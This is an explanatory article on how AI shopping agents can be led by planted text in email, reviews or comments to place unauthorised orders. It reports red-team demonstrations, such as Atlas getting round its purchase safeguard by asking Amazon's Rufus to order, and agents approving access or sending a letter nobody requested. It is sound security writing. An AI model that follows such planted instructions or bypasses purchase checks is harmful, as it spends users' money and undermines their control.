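# Unauthorised purchases by AI shopping agents that follow instructions in email

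## What is an email-triggered purchase, and when is it unauthorised?

An email-triggered purchase is an order that an AI system places with an online shop because of something it read in its user's email. Often the user wants this. For example, a flatmate writes that the printer is out of ink, the user tells an assistant to deal with the morning's mail, and the assistant orders more ink. The purchase is unauthorised when the user neither asked for it nor left it to the assistant's judgement. The same applies to a step towards a purchase, such as adding an item to the cart. Payment law has its own tests for "unauthorised", which may give a different answer.

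The worrying case is an email from a stranger. Anyone who knows a user's address can send mail to it, and if the assistant that reads the mail can also shop, it may follow the stranger's instructions and charge a purchase to the user's card.

### How an agent reaches a shop

A shopping agent is an AI system that uses an online shop on a user's behalf. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The user makes a request in ordinary words, and the model chooses an action. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text or a screenshot. This repeats until the model has an answer for the user.

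One of the two ways agents reach shops is by operating the website as a person does. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such an agent, built into the company's Atlas browser, which looks at pages, clicks and types inside the user's own browser, "just as you would". Other agents use a browser on a rented computer in a data centre, but the shop receives much the same clicks.

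The other way is to call the shop's software interface, a set of commands that the shop publishes for programs. Shopify, whose software runs the online stores of many independent merchants, now has three such commands for checkout, according to The Paypers' *Shopify lets AI agents complete checkout via WebMCP*. One reads the checkout, another changes details such as the address or delivery option, and the third places the order once the buyer has authorised it. Google and several large retailers have built a shared format for the same purpose, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which TechRadar's *Google is going all-out on "agentic shopping" with new AI ecommerce tools* describes as a common language for agents and shops. The two routes overlap because Shopify's new commands run inside the buyer's browser, so an agent can work in that browser without clicking the shop's buttons.

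An interface gives the shop and the payment company more information about a purchase. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, for instance, has the agent's side pay with a single-use token that carries a maximum amount and an expiry date. A web page built for people has no obvious place for such a limit. But an order can stay under the limit and still be wrong, whichever route the agent used.

### Products that join mail and shopping

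By late 2026 at least three widely available consumer products could both read a user's mail and buy things.

Meta (2026) introduced Muse in September, first in the United States. Users decide whether Muse may read their email and whether it may also send messages. It can open a browser and fill in forms, and it pays through Link, a wallet run by the payments company Stripe. If a shop accepts Link, Muse can use the customer's saved payment method. Otherwise, Link issues a single-use card for the approved purchase, according to Stripe.

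OpenAI's equivalent is called dots. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that users can connect accounts including Google, Microsoft and iCloud mail, and that a dot can order from places including Instacart, DoorDash, Walmart and Best Buy. If a shop has no ready-made connection, the dot can operate its website from a computer in the cloud and, if the user approves, fill in a saved login. OpenAI also plans to give each dot an email address so that users can forward messages to it. When a dot has no task, it does research in the background, but The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that in this mode it can only read, and cannot send messages or control the browser until someone gives it work.

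Google's agent was called Gemini Spark until November and is now called Tasks in Gemini. Engadget's *How to use Google Gemini to automate tasks* describes its links to Gmail and to "auto browse", the feature that lets Gemini operate websites in Chrome. Google opened the agent to non-subscribers in six countries on 17 November, but only users in the United States can have it pay for things, according to Clubic's *L’agent IA de Gemini peut désormais appeler le garagiste et prendre rendez-vous*. Google has demonstrated something close to an email-triggered purchase with auto browse, in which the user uploads a photo of party decorations and the agent finds similar ones and puts them in the cart, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*.

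All three companies describe a confirmation step, in which the user must approve a specific action before the agent takes it. OpenAI requires approval of every purchase. Google designed its agent to ask before ordering, but a user can set a spending limit and consent in advance.

Muse has more than 10 million users, but according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*, DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents. Amazon has blocked Muse from its site. Many more people therefore have an agent that can make such a purchase than regularly let one shop.

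### What a logged-in session gives the agent

When a person signs in to a shop's website, the site stores a marker in the browser and treats every later action from that browser as the account holder's, without asking for the password again. This is called a logged-in session. The site also treats an agent's actions as the account holder's, whether the agent works in that same browser or signs in from its own computer with a saved password.

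At a typical large shop, an agent signed in to the user's account can use the saved cards, saved addresses and order history. It can pay without typing a card number, ship without asking for an address, and find last year's paper cups and order them again. These features make the agent useful, but they let it place an order the user never wanted just as easily.

Theft of card details and unwanted orders are separate dangers, and the companies' assurances mostly address theft. Meta promises that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, although it can use them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), on the payment feature that dots use, makes a similar promise about card details. Hiding the card number protects it from theft, but the agent can still place an unwanted order with the hidden card, since a shop needs only a valid payment to send the goods. The safeguard against unwanted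 orders is the approval that both companies ask for, which is a separate mechanism with its own weaknesses.

An ordinary session doesn't distinguish the agent from the customer, but shops can also set separate limits for agents. Walmart announced in October 2026 that each agent would get its own profile inside the customer's account, so that its purchases show up separately from the customer's. Under the plan, according to the Polish trade report *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, agents receive no card data and cannot change the payment method, and the customer approves each purchase unless they have chosen a spending limit.

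OpenAI advises people to keep the Atlas agent logged out whenever a task does not require an account. That is sensible for comparing prices but less useful for buying, because an agent generally has to be signed in to an account to pay with a card saved there.

### The steps of an order

Shops name and arrange the steps differently, but an online order nearly always passes through these five:

1. **Search.** The agent looks for a product. Nothing changes in the account beyond the browsing history.
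2. **Cart.** The agent adds the product. Adding to a cart spends nothing by itself, and the user can remove the item. If nobody notices it, though, it may still be there at the next checkout.
3. **Address.** The agent picks a saved address or enters a new one. The user can correct this freely until the order goes in, and often for a short while afterwards.
4. **Payment method.** The agent selects a saved card or a wallet. Selecting a card does not charge it.
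5. **Final order.** The agent submits the order, and the shop takes the payment or reserves the money and starts to fulfil it.

Only the last step commits the user's money, and whether the user can get it back depends on the goods. A shop will often cancel an order for plates that have not left the warehouse, and the buyer can usually return plates that have. A digital gift card is a code that whoever receives it can spend within minutes. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Using your ChatGPT balance*, funds from the company's own gift cards stay with the account that redeemed them, and nobody can turn them into cash except where the law requires it. Other issuers may be more generous, but gift cards still illustrate the danger better than plates do, because a right of return is of little use once somebody else has used the code.

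Some agents stop before the fifth step. At Instacart, Google's agent fills the cart and then hands control back to the user, Clubic reports. On Shopify's stores, agents could search and build carts before the company let them complete the checkout. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user sees the merchant, items, total and card, and approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. However, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports OpenAI's caution that an approved payment does not necessarily mean the shop has accepted the order.

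A claim that an agent "bought" something needs checking. A demonstration that ends with a strange item in the cart proves that an outsider can steer the agent, but not that the outsider can get the money.

### Three ways to end up with an unwanted order

Sometimes an agent misreads its own user without anyone trying to deceive it. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco start-up, told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it got him one for a fee of 30,000 dollars, which he could not afford. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* takes this story from the New York Times. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet made the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a request contains conflicting instructions.

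Sometimes text on a shop's page steers the agent to the wrong product. OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of a holiday search in which someone has hidden text in a review or a comment on a listing so that the AI recommends the wrong place to stay. The user did want to book something, but the text changes which place the AI recommends. The example also shows that the boundary of this category is unclear, since the text can come from the seller or from a third party who posts it under the seller's product.

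The remaining cause is a message in which an outsider instructs the agent to buy something. The user may not have had any purchase in mind. This is a planted instruction, meaning text that someone puts where an agent will read it so that the agent acts on it. The technical name is indirect prompt injection. A "prompt" is the text that a model receives, and the injection is "indirect" because the attacker never communicates with the model directly. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the technique to phishing, with the AI in the place of the person who gets the fraudulent email. It can work because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text and may treat the email as part of the request.

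In *AutoDojo*, a test suite for attacks on agents, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trust the user, the model and the software that runs it. They do not trust anything the agent fetches, because an adversary may have written it and the agent cannot tell from the text alone. Their attacker has no access to the agent's workings and only needs to write in one place that the agent will read, which is very easy with email. The attacker may want either an action the user never requested or a legitimate action with details the attacker chooses. In a shop, the first could be buying a gift card nobody wanted, and the second could be sending the plates the user asked for to the wrong house.

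It is useful to separate the causes because they call for somewhat different remedies. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the safety document for an early browser agent released in January 2025, listed planted instructions and the model's own hard-to-reverse mistakes as distinct risks. A later card for a version built on the o3 model describes the safeguards for each. OpenAI had the agent refuse the riskiest tasks to limit mistakes, and trained the model to resist planted instructions. It also guarded against planted instructions with a monitor that watched the screen and paused the agent if something looked suspicious. For both risks, the card lists user confirmation and a requirement that the user keep watch while the agent is on an email site.

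### The party

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent, "go through my mail and sort out what we need for Saturday's party". The agent can read the mailbox and is logged in to a shop that has a saved card. The user's partner has emailed to ask for paper plates that cost 12 dollars. A stranger has also emailed to ask for a 200-dollar gift card, with the request disguised as a reminder about the party.

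Most people would say that the plates are authorised even though the user never mentioned them, because they are for the party, they cost little, and the person who asked for them lives in the house. The gift card is unauthorised because the user left it to the agent to work out what the party needs, which does not include giving a stranger 200 dollars. The consent boundary is the line between what a request allows the agent to do and what needs a fresh decision by the user, and it lies somewhere between these two purchases. If the agent puts the gift card in the cart and stops, it has taken an unauthorised step, but the user has lost nothing yet. If it submits the order, the purchase is unauthorised and the user may well have lost the money.

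Whether a purchase is authorised depends largely on how the user phrased the request. Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much they leave open. "Order one pack of the 12-dollar plates" is fully specified, because it names the action and all its details. "Buy the plates my partner wrote about" is parameter-open, because the action is fixed but the details come from the email. The party request is action-open, because it does not mention buying and what should happen depends on the email.

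OpenAI warns against almost exactly this kind of request. Its example is "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", and it recommends asking for specific things instead. The advice is sound, but following it means reading the mail and writing out the shopping list, which is most of the work people want the agent to do. Ma and colleagues observe that typical requests are looser, since users delegate details rather than spell out every action, so the person in the example is not being unusually careless.

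The agent also cannot solve the problem by ignoring everything in the mailbox, because that would prevent it from buying the plates as well as the gift card.

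## How does a sentence in an email become an item in the cart?

### From the request to the order

In the party example, the stranger's gift card can end up in the cart without anyone stealing a password or breaking into the shop. This happens because each step loses information that somebody would need at the next step to stop it.

The first loss of information occurs in the user's request. The user knows roughly how much the party should cost, and that their partner may add to the shopping list but a stranger may not. The request includes neither, so the agent has to guess both.

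The agent then calls its mail tool, which fetches the messages and returns them as text. This text joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier steps in the model's context, which is everything the model has to work from when it chooses an action. The partner's message and the stranger's message arrive there in the same form. Each probably carries a sender's name, but the name is also just text to the model, and senders can type any name. Even if the mail provider has checked where a message came from, the result may never reach the model.

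Next, the model revises its plan from a vague aim to a list that includes plates and a gift card. The list may not record which email led to which item, so a user who glanced at it might think the gift card was the agent's idea, or the partner's.

When the agent calls the shop, it sends little more than a product and a quantity. It doesn't include the email or the user's request, so the shop has nothing to compare the order with.

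The shop checks the session using a cookie, a marker it stored in the browser when the customer signed in. Traditionally, according to W3C, the web's standards body, the browser attaches the cookie to every request to that site, no matter who caused the request. A valid cookie therefore shows that the order came through the customer's session, but not that the customer wanted a gift card.

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested this chain with access rights instead of goods. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page described an outside program's request for account access as holding up the work, and the agent opened the request and approved it. In the other scenario, the user delegated some setup work, and the page supplied the web address that would receive the account's billing data. With agents running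 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 undefended runs and in none of the 92 runs that used a harmless note instead. The test server required no login or extra confirmation, so the experiment shows what happens without other safeguards, which a real shop may have.

### Why the model cannot tell whose words it is reading

SQL injection is the best-known earlier case of software treating data as commands. An attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a website, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this by sending the developer's command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text as data whatever it contains.

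In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the same remedy is not available for language models. A model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing enforces a division between instructions and text it is only meant to read.

Developers can add labels around an email to mark it as outside material, and they can train the model to give the user's words priority. Both measures help, but the model respects the labels only because it was trained to, and an attacker can write text that imitates them. The security firm Trail of Bits tested Perplexity's Comet browser before its launch and found that the agent often acted on web-page text that posed as a message from the user (*Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*).

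Telling the model the rule is not dependable either. Hossen added an instruction that only the user's task could authorise an approval, and 7 of 10 attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 still succeeded. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 succeeded on a different version of the test pages, which labelled the parties and used technical terms for access rights. Ten runs is a small sample, but the gap suggests that a developer who tested the instruction on the second version would have been far too confident in it.

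### Why a plausible message is harder to refuse

If the user asks for a summary and an email demands a bank transfer, the mismatch is a warning sign. An instruction to buy a gift card, disguised as a party reminder, gives the model much less evidence of an attack. The party request is close to the worst case because almost anything a shop sells could be for a party.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that looking for instructions hidden in data misses this kind of attack. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The request is ordinary, and whether the agent should act on it depends on whether the approval is real. An agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore the true ones.

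One test used 4,200 pairs of work emails, which differed only in whether a clause claimed that the assistant already had permission to act. Two of Meta's filters for planted instructions scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test is a little unfair to the filters because they read only the email, and a filter cannot identify a false claim of permission without checking what the user has allowed.

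The agents, which did have the user's request, were not much better. When the user had asked only for a summary, an agent running on Meta's older Llama 3.3 model still sent a reply in 54 per cent of cases with the false claim and 50 per cent without it, so the claim made little difference. A request in an email was enough to make the model act about half the time.

An agent can also treat permission for one request as permission for another. In a further test, a colleague's email contained one request that the user had authorised and another that needed the user's approval. Nobody in the scenario was lying. GPT-5.2 carried out the unapproved request in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user stated the limit explicitly, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models. In the party example, the partner might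 ask for plates and pass on somebody else's request for a gift card in the same message. The agent has good reason to trust the partner about the plates, and it extends that trust to the gift card.

A good fit also makes the mistake harder to spot afterwards. In one of Hossen's runs, GPT-5.5 told the user that it had found a blocker, approved the access and cleared the way for the export, which a busy person would probably read as good news.

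### The confused deputy

Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that has authority and is tricked into using it for someone who has none. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

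The user had no right to touch the billing file. The compiler had permission but no reason to touch it, and the damage came from combining that permission with the user's choice of file. In the party example, the logged-in session supplies the permission and the stranger's email supplies the choice of product.

Hardy observes that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. A mail assistant can also become unsafe when it gains a new permission. While it can only summarise, a planted instruction spoils a summary. Once the user connects it to a shop with a saved card, the same weakness in the same model can cost the user 200 dollars.

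Hardy's remedy was to combine the choice of file and the permission to write to it in a single object, which he called a capability. The user gives the compiler this object instead of a file name, so nobody can make the compiler write to a file they have no right to change. A shopping equivalent would be permission to buy "these plates, up to 12 dollars", whereas a logged-in session covers anything the account can buy.

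The comparison with the compiler is imperfect. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that the classic confused deputy is unsure whom it is serving, whereas an agent is unsure what its user intended. An agent can be certain that it works for the user and still conclude that the user would want the gift card. Some researchers also define "confused deputy" more narrowly. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), it is an agent that uses its own permissions to get its user something the user isn't allowed to have, such as the whole staff's salary figures. The gift card doesn't fit that definition, because the user is allowed to buy one and only the stranger lacks authority.

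David C thinks the more important difference is that engineers can fix a classic confused deputy, while language models are "inherently confusable". He advises developers to limit what a confused model can do.

### Why the browser's own rules do not stop it

Browsers and shops already have defences against a site that tries to use somebody else's session. In cross-site request forgery, a person who is signed in to a shop visits a malicious page, which makes the browser send an order to the shop. The browser attaches the shop's cookie, so the shop accepts the order. This closely resembles what happens when a shopping agent is misled, and Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) draws the same comparison for attacks in which an agent reuses the user's cookies.

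Sites defend themselves by checking that a request comes from their own form. A shop can, for instance, put a secret value that other sites can't read into its form, and refuse any order without it. This doesn't work against an agent, because the agent opens the shop's site and submits the shop's own form, with the secret value included. As Hossen notes, the check cannot distinguish the agent's request from the user's.

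The same-origin policy is a broader rule that limits what one site can do to another. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol (http or https), host name and port number. The browser stops a script on one origin from reading data that belongs to another, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read a bank statement open in another. The policy applies only to scripts, so a user can still copy an address from an email and paste it into a shop's website.

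An agent automatically carries information between sites, which a user would otherwise have to copy by hand. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that what an agent reads on one site stays in its history when it moves to the next, so it can connect sites that the browser keeps apart. They compare planted text to a script that runs in the agent instead of the browser.

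Forbidding agents to cross between sites would defeat their purpose. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. The party request works the same way, except that the agent reads a mailbox instead of a recipe. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents early in 2026 and concluded that in several of them the same-origin policy was only as strong as the agent's resistance to planted instructions. Their one complete attack stole data. They showed only that the preconditions existed for forging actions on another site, such as placing an unwanted order.

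In its audit of Perplexity's Comet browser, Trail of Bits divided the system into two zones that should be trusted to different degrees. These were the user's machine, which held cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and the agent. The agent's tools for fetching pages, searching the history and controlling the browser carried data between the two. Because the browser was signed in to Gmail, those tools could also reach the user's mail. In the audit, a malicious web page got the agent to fetch that mail and send it out. An email that led to a purchase would use the same tools, but the agent would read the instructions in the mailbox and follow them at the shop.

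In its 2026 article, Trail of Bits describes a more general model that treats the chat, outside servers, each website the user visits and the wider internet as separate zones. Buying the gift card takes only two transfers between zones. Outside text has to enter the chat, and something from the chat has to change a site where the user is signed in. No private information has to leak, so a safeguard that checks only for leaks could miss the purchase.

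The firm suggests extending the same-origin policy to agents. Once an agent had read material from one site, it could send requests only to that site, and after reading from two it could send none. An agent that had opened the mailbox could then buy nothing from the shop. This would block the gift card order, but it would also block the order for the plates, because both require the agent to read the mailbox and then send a request to the shop.

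### Mail on request and mail unprompted

A user who asks an agent to read email has modest protection, because the agent can compare the emails with the task and the user is probably still around when it reports back. In an OpenAI demonstration, a model trained to find weaknesses planted an email in a test inbox, and the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent found the email while working on the reply, which it never wrote, and instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name. A planted instruction can therefore succeed even when it is unrelated to the task, and it can stay in the inbox until some task leads the agent to it.

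An agent that processes mail as it arrives has less basis for judging a message, because it has only a standing instruction such as "keep on top of my mail", which nearly any message fits. The sender also decides when the agent acts, and can choose a time such as three in the morning. OpenAI's dots avoid the most direct form of this danger because they are limited to reading when they have no task. But if an agent keeps notes on what it reads in the background, a planted instruction could still affect a later task.

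An agent seems less likely to comply with a request outside its remit once it has seen a run of legitimate ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a user delegate one kind of work to an agent, then had a sender ask for something else. With no earlier requests to learn from, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 complied in 30 to 36 per cent of cases. After a run of legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7 per cent for Claude and about 24 per cent for the other two. An agent may therefore be most likely to comply when it is newly installed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that an attacker who can shape the early requests may teach the agent the wrong limits.

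Agents that volunteer suggestions give outsiders a subtler way to influence purchases. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the provider of a product write text that a GPT-5 assistant would read when choosing what to recommend. The provider knew nothing about the user, but the assistant used its own knowledge of the user to argue for the provider's product. Acceptance of the product rose in all 18 combinations of test environment and simulated user, by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points depending on the environment. The users were language models, the text was not email, and the experiment did not compare unprompted agents with ones that wait for a request. It does show that an outsider may not need the agent to buy anything on its own, since a well-argued suggestion may persuade the user to approve the purchase.

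### Will better models end the problem?

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it was optimistic that finding attacks early and retraining its models against them would keep reducing the risk. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security was less hopeful. He said such testing catches obvious failures but does not settle whose instructions an agent should follow, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

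There are two separate reasons to expect the problem to last. David C's reason is that today's models have no real boundary between instructions and data, so it would no longer apply if somebody built a model that had one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's reason would still apply to such a model, because it concerns what the agent can know.

Suppose the agent finds a message, apparently from the partner, that asks for a 200-dollar gift card for the host. Either the partner or a stranger could have written it, and nothing the agent can check differs between the two cases. The agent must therefore buy the card with the same probability, *p*, in both. The stranger succeeds with probability *p*, and the partner's genuine request fails with probability 1 − *p*, so the two failure rates add up to 1 however capable the model is. For example, an agent that refuses nine in ten forged requests also refuses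 nine in ten genuine ones.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it applies only to pairs of messages that the agent cannot tell apart. The authors say they have not proved that such pairs will always exist, since this depends on what the agent can verify. The argument also doesn't establish how common these messages are. A model that detected every clumsy forgery would still prevent many unwanted orders.

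An agent can also get more information. The paper mentions cryptographic proof of who sent a message, a check against outside records, and a question to the user. For a gift card, asking the user takes a few seconds, and the answer distinguishes the two cases. According to the argument, no agent can always help and never be fooled without ever asking. Human assistants can't do this either, and people still employ them.

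A stronger reply is that a purchase can be blocked even after the model has been deceived. Hossen tested a check at the receiving service, which accepted a request only if it matched what the user's task had named before the agent started. The notes on the page still fooled the agents into sending the unauthorised request in all 70 runs with the check in place, but the service refused every one. It allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

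Somebody has to write down what the user authorised, but the party request names no product, shop or price. In Hossen's setup task, the user similarly delegated the work without naming a web address, and the check treated this as authorising no address. A shop that applied the same rule to the party would refuse both the gift card and the plates. To get the plates, the user would have to name them in advance or approve them when the agent found them.

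## Has this been shown on real products?

Researchers have shown parts of this attack. They have led real shopping agents to buy from a fake shop, to fill an Amazon cart for delivery to somebody else, and to order a product the user never asked for. In separate tests, they have used emails to make agents leak data and hand over accounts. But no public demonstration up to late November 2026 appears to show an email making an agent fill a cart or place an order, and no public report appears to confirm that an outsider has stolen from a real customer this way.

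### A watch from a fake Walmart

In August 2025, the security firm Guardio built a fake Walmart store and opened it in Perplexity's Comet browser. Guardio's *Scamlexity* reports that when the researchers typed "Buy me an Apple Watch", Comet sometimes put the watch in the cart, filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, and submitted the order without asking. In other runs it refused because the site looked suspicious, or stopped and asked the user to finish the checkout.

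Guardio lists the three outcomes but doesn't say how many times it ran the test or how often each one occurred. The Hacker News reported that Comet stopped only occasionally, but Guardio's own account doesn't include that detail. The test shows that Comet could pay a fake shop without asking the user, but not how likely it was to do so.

This test also involved no planted instruction. The user wanted a watch and the agent ordered one, so the mistake was trusting the shop. Guardio says the site had plenty of clues that it wasn't Walmart, and that Comet ignored them because checking the shop wasn't part of its task. Guardio points out that a spam email could have brought the user to such a site, but in the test the shop was already open when the user made the request.

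In a separate test, Guardio did start from an email. Its researchers wrote from a new ProtonMail address, posing as an investment manager at Wells Fargo, and included a link to a phishing page that criminals were using at the time. Comet marked the message as a task from the bank and opened the link without checking it. At the false login page, it prompted the user to enter their credentials and helped fill in the form. This exposed the user to the theft of their bank login, but the agent made no purchase.

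Google Safe Browsing, the browser's built-in warning service, flagged neither site. This is unsurprising for the shop, which the researchers had only just made, but the phishing page had been active for several days.

In a third test, a message that claimed to be from a doctor's office led Comet to a page where hidden text got it to click a button that downloaded a file. The file was harmless, but a criminal could have used a malicious one. Guardio told The Hacker News that ChatGPT's agent mode also clicked the button, although the file was saved to the agent's isolated computer instead of the user's.

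Guardio's report includes no response from Perplexity. Guardio recommends that AI browsers adopt phishing detection and checks on web addresses, which is close to what it sells. It therefore has little incentive to publish a test in which the browser refused every time, though that is no reason to doubt that the purchases happened.

### An Amazon cart with a stranger's address

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, presented a more serious case at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser began with a comment on the social network X. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the user made a routine request, such as signing up for a newsletter mentioned in a post. The comment diverted Atlas to Amazon, where the user was logged in. Atlas added items to the cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's.

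A safeguard then stopped Atlas from pressing the final purchase button. Zenity reports that Atlas instead asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order on the victim's card. SecurityWeek and CTech differ slightly on how far this went, and neither mentions a delivery. SecurityWeek describes the research as demonstrating unauthorised Amazon purchases, while CTech writes that Atlas was manipulated into "preparing" a purchase and that the other assistant was used to complete it.

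Of the cases made public so far, this one is the closest to what a thief would want, because the victim would pay and the attacker would receive the goods. It also shows the limits of guarding only the last step of an order. Atlas had already changed the cart and the address before the safeguard stopped it. The safeguard also covered only Atlas's own click, not an order placed through another assistant.

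In December 2025, OpenAI cited explicit confirmation of payments as one of the protections for Atlas users, Nolan reported. Zenity reported its findings the following month and OpenAI acknowledged them, but the weakness was still unpatched when Zenity published, according to SecurityWeek. The attack is hard to patch, according to the same article, because it relies on the browser's intended functions of reading web pages and acting on other sites where the user is logged in.

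OpenAI withdrew Atlas that August, but apparently for other reasons. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date the browser would stop working, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), now carries a notice that the browser "has since been deprecated". The closure was public by 10 July, about a month before Zenity's presentation. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes it as part of a reshuffle in which OpenAI cut side projects to compete with Anthropic.

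Nobody can repeat Zenity's test on Atlas now, but OpenAI moved the browser's agent functions into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. These functions can still log in to accounts. Zenity's result doesn't show whether the same attack would work there, since OpenAI may have changed the safeguards during the move.

### An order from a product review

The clearest case of an order the user never wanted comes from university research. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted a fake review on a shopping page, then asked Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, to summarise the reviews. The fake review caused the agent to mistake one button for another and press "Buy Now" while trying to read more reviews. The paper reports that this placed a one-click order, and that the attack still worked with Claude Opus 4.8, then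 among Anthropic's latest models.

Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click something on the page but did not specify what or why, so a user had no way to tell that the click would buy something.

Two other agents, Google's Antigravity and the independent Nanobrowser, could also have their clicks redirected. Atlas resisted the attack because it gave the buttons on a page random labels that an outsider could not easily predict, whereas the other three agents numbered them in order. This safeguard is in the software around the model, so it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. Zenity did lead Atlas to an Amazon checkout, however, so a product that resists one kind of planted text may still be vulnerable to another.

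Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' reports, while Nanobrowser's developers had not replied when the paper appeared.

Unlike a typical planted instruction, the review does not give the agent a new task. The agent continues the user's task but mistakes the outsider's text for reliable information from its own software. Choi and colleagues describe how this could happen in a mailbox, where the model could mistake part of a stranger's message for a second email from somebody the user knows. In the party example, the request for a gift card would then seem to come from the partner. An agent that had learned to obey only the partner would still be vulnerable, because it would be wrong about who was writing.

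### What emails have achieved so far

Zenity's email demonstration also used Claude in Chrome. The user asked for a summary of the latest emails, one of which the attacker had sent. The attacker obtained copies of the user's Gmail messages, access to the whole Google Drive, and control of the user's Slack and X accounts. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* adds that the attacker took over the user's Claude account, and that the attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. The demonstration did not include a purchase, although someone who controls an account may not need an agent to misuse it.

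Zenity reported the findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic classified them as "informative", a label companies use for reports they find useful but do not treat as flaws needing an immediate fix.

Zenity also demonstrated attacks on Comet, Google's Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. Notebookcheck reports that some vendors issued patches while others described the behaviour as intended. In one of the Comet attacks, the attacker used a calendar invitation to obtain the contents of the user's password manager. Perplexity blocked the agent's access to files on the computer, but Zenity got past the block twice. Zenity says each fix stopped only the method it had reported. It benefits from that conclusion because it sells protection for these products, though vendors also benefit from describing a costly problem as intended behaviour.

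Two tests on Atlas have each shown part of an email-triggered purchase. In OpenAI's own test, described earlier, a planted email led to the unwanted resignation letter. In the other, a comment on X made the agent fill a shopping cart. The tests took place at different times, perhaps on different versions of Atlas, and nobody appears to have published a test in which an email makes the agent fill a cart.

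The combination is plausible, because the model receives emails and comments in the same form. The strongest reason for doubt is that developers guard purchases more closely than many other actions. An agent that sends a letter or shares a folder on a stranger's instructions might still stop at the checkout, as Atlas did when it reached Amazon's purchase button.

### The reported flaws in Muse

Muse can both read mail and pay, so any way of taking control of it is relevant here. Press reports between September and November 2026 described three problems, none of which involved an email leading to a purchase.

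Patrick Wardle, founder of the security non-profit Objective-See, found the first flaw, which is in Muse's Mac app. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue*, the attacker must already have access to the victim's Mac, and the victim must use voice dictation and have connected other apps to Muse. The attacker can then obtain the token that identifies the victim to Muse and give the assistant orders.

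Wardle said that this let him use Muse's privileges "to do whatever we want". TechRadar lists demonstrations of writing malicious files and taking pictures, but not of making a purchase. An attacker who already controls somebody's computer has other ways to spend the owner's money, so the flaw adds less risk than the term "zero-day" suggests. The term means only that the developer had no fix ready when the flaw became known.

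When TechRadar published, Meta had neither commented nor issued a patch. The Ukrainian site Finance.ua reports that Meta discovered and fixed a critical flaw that could let an attacker take control of Muse and use its permissions. This sounds like the flaw Wardle found, but if so, the site is wrong to credit Meta with discovering it. The report is also weak evidence of a fix, because it appears as an aside in an article about banks.

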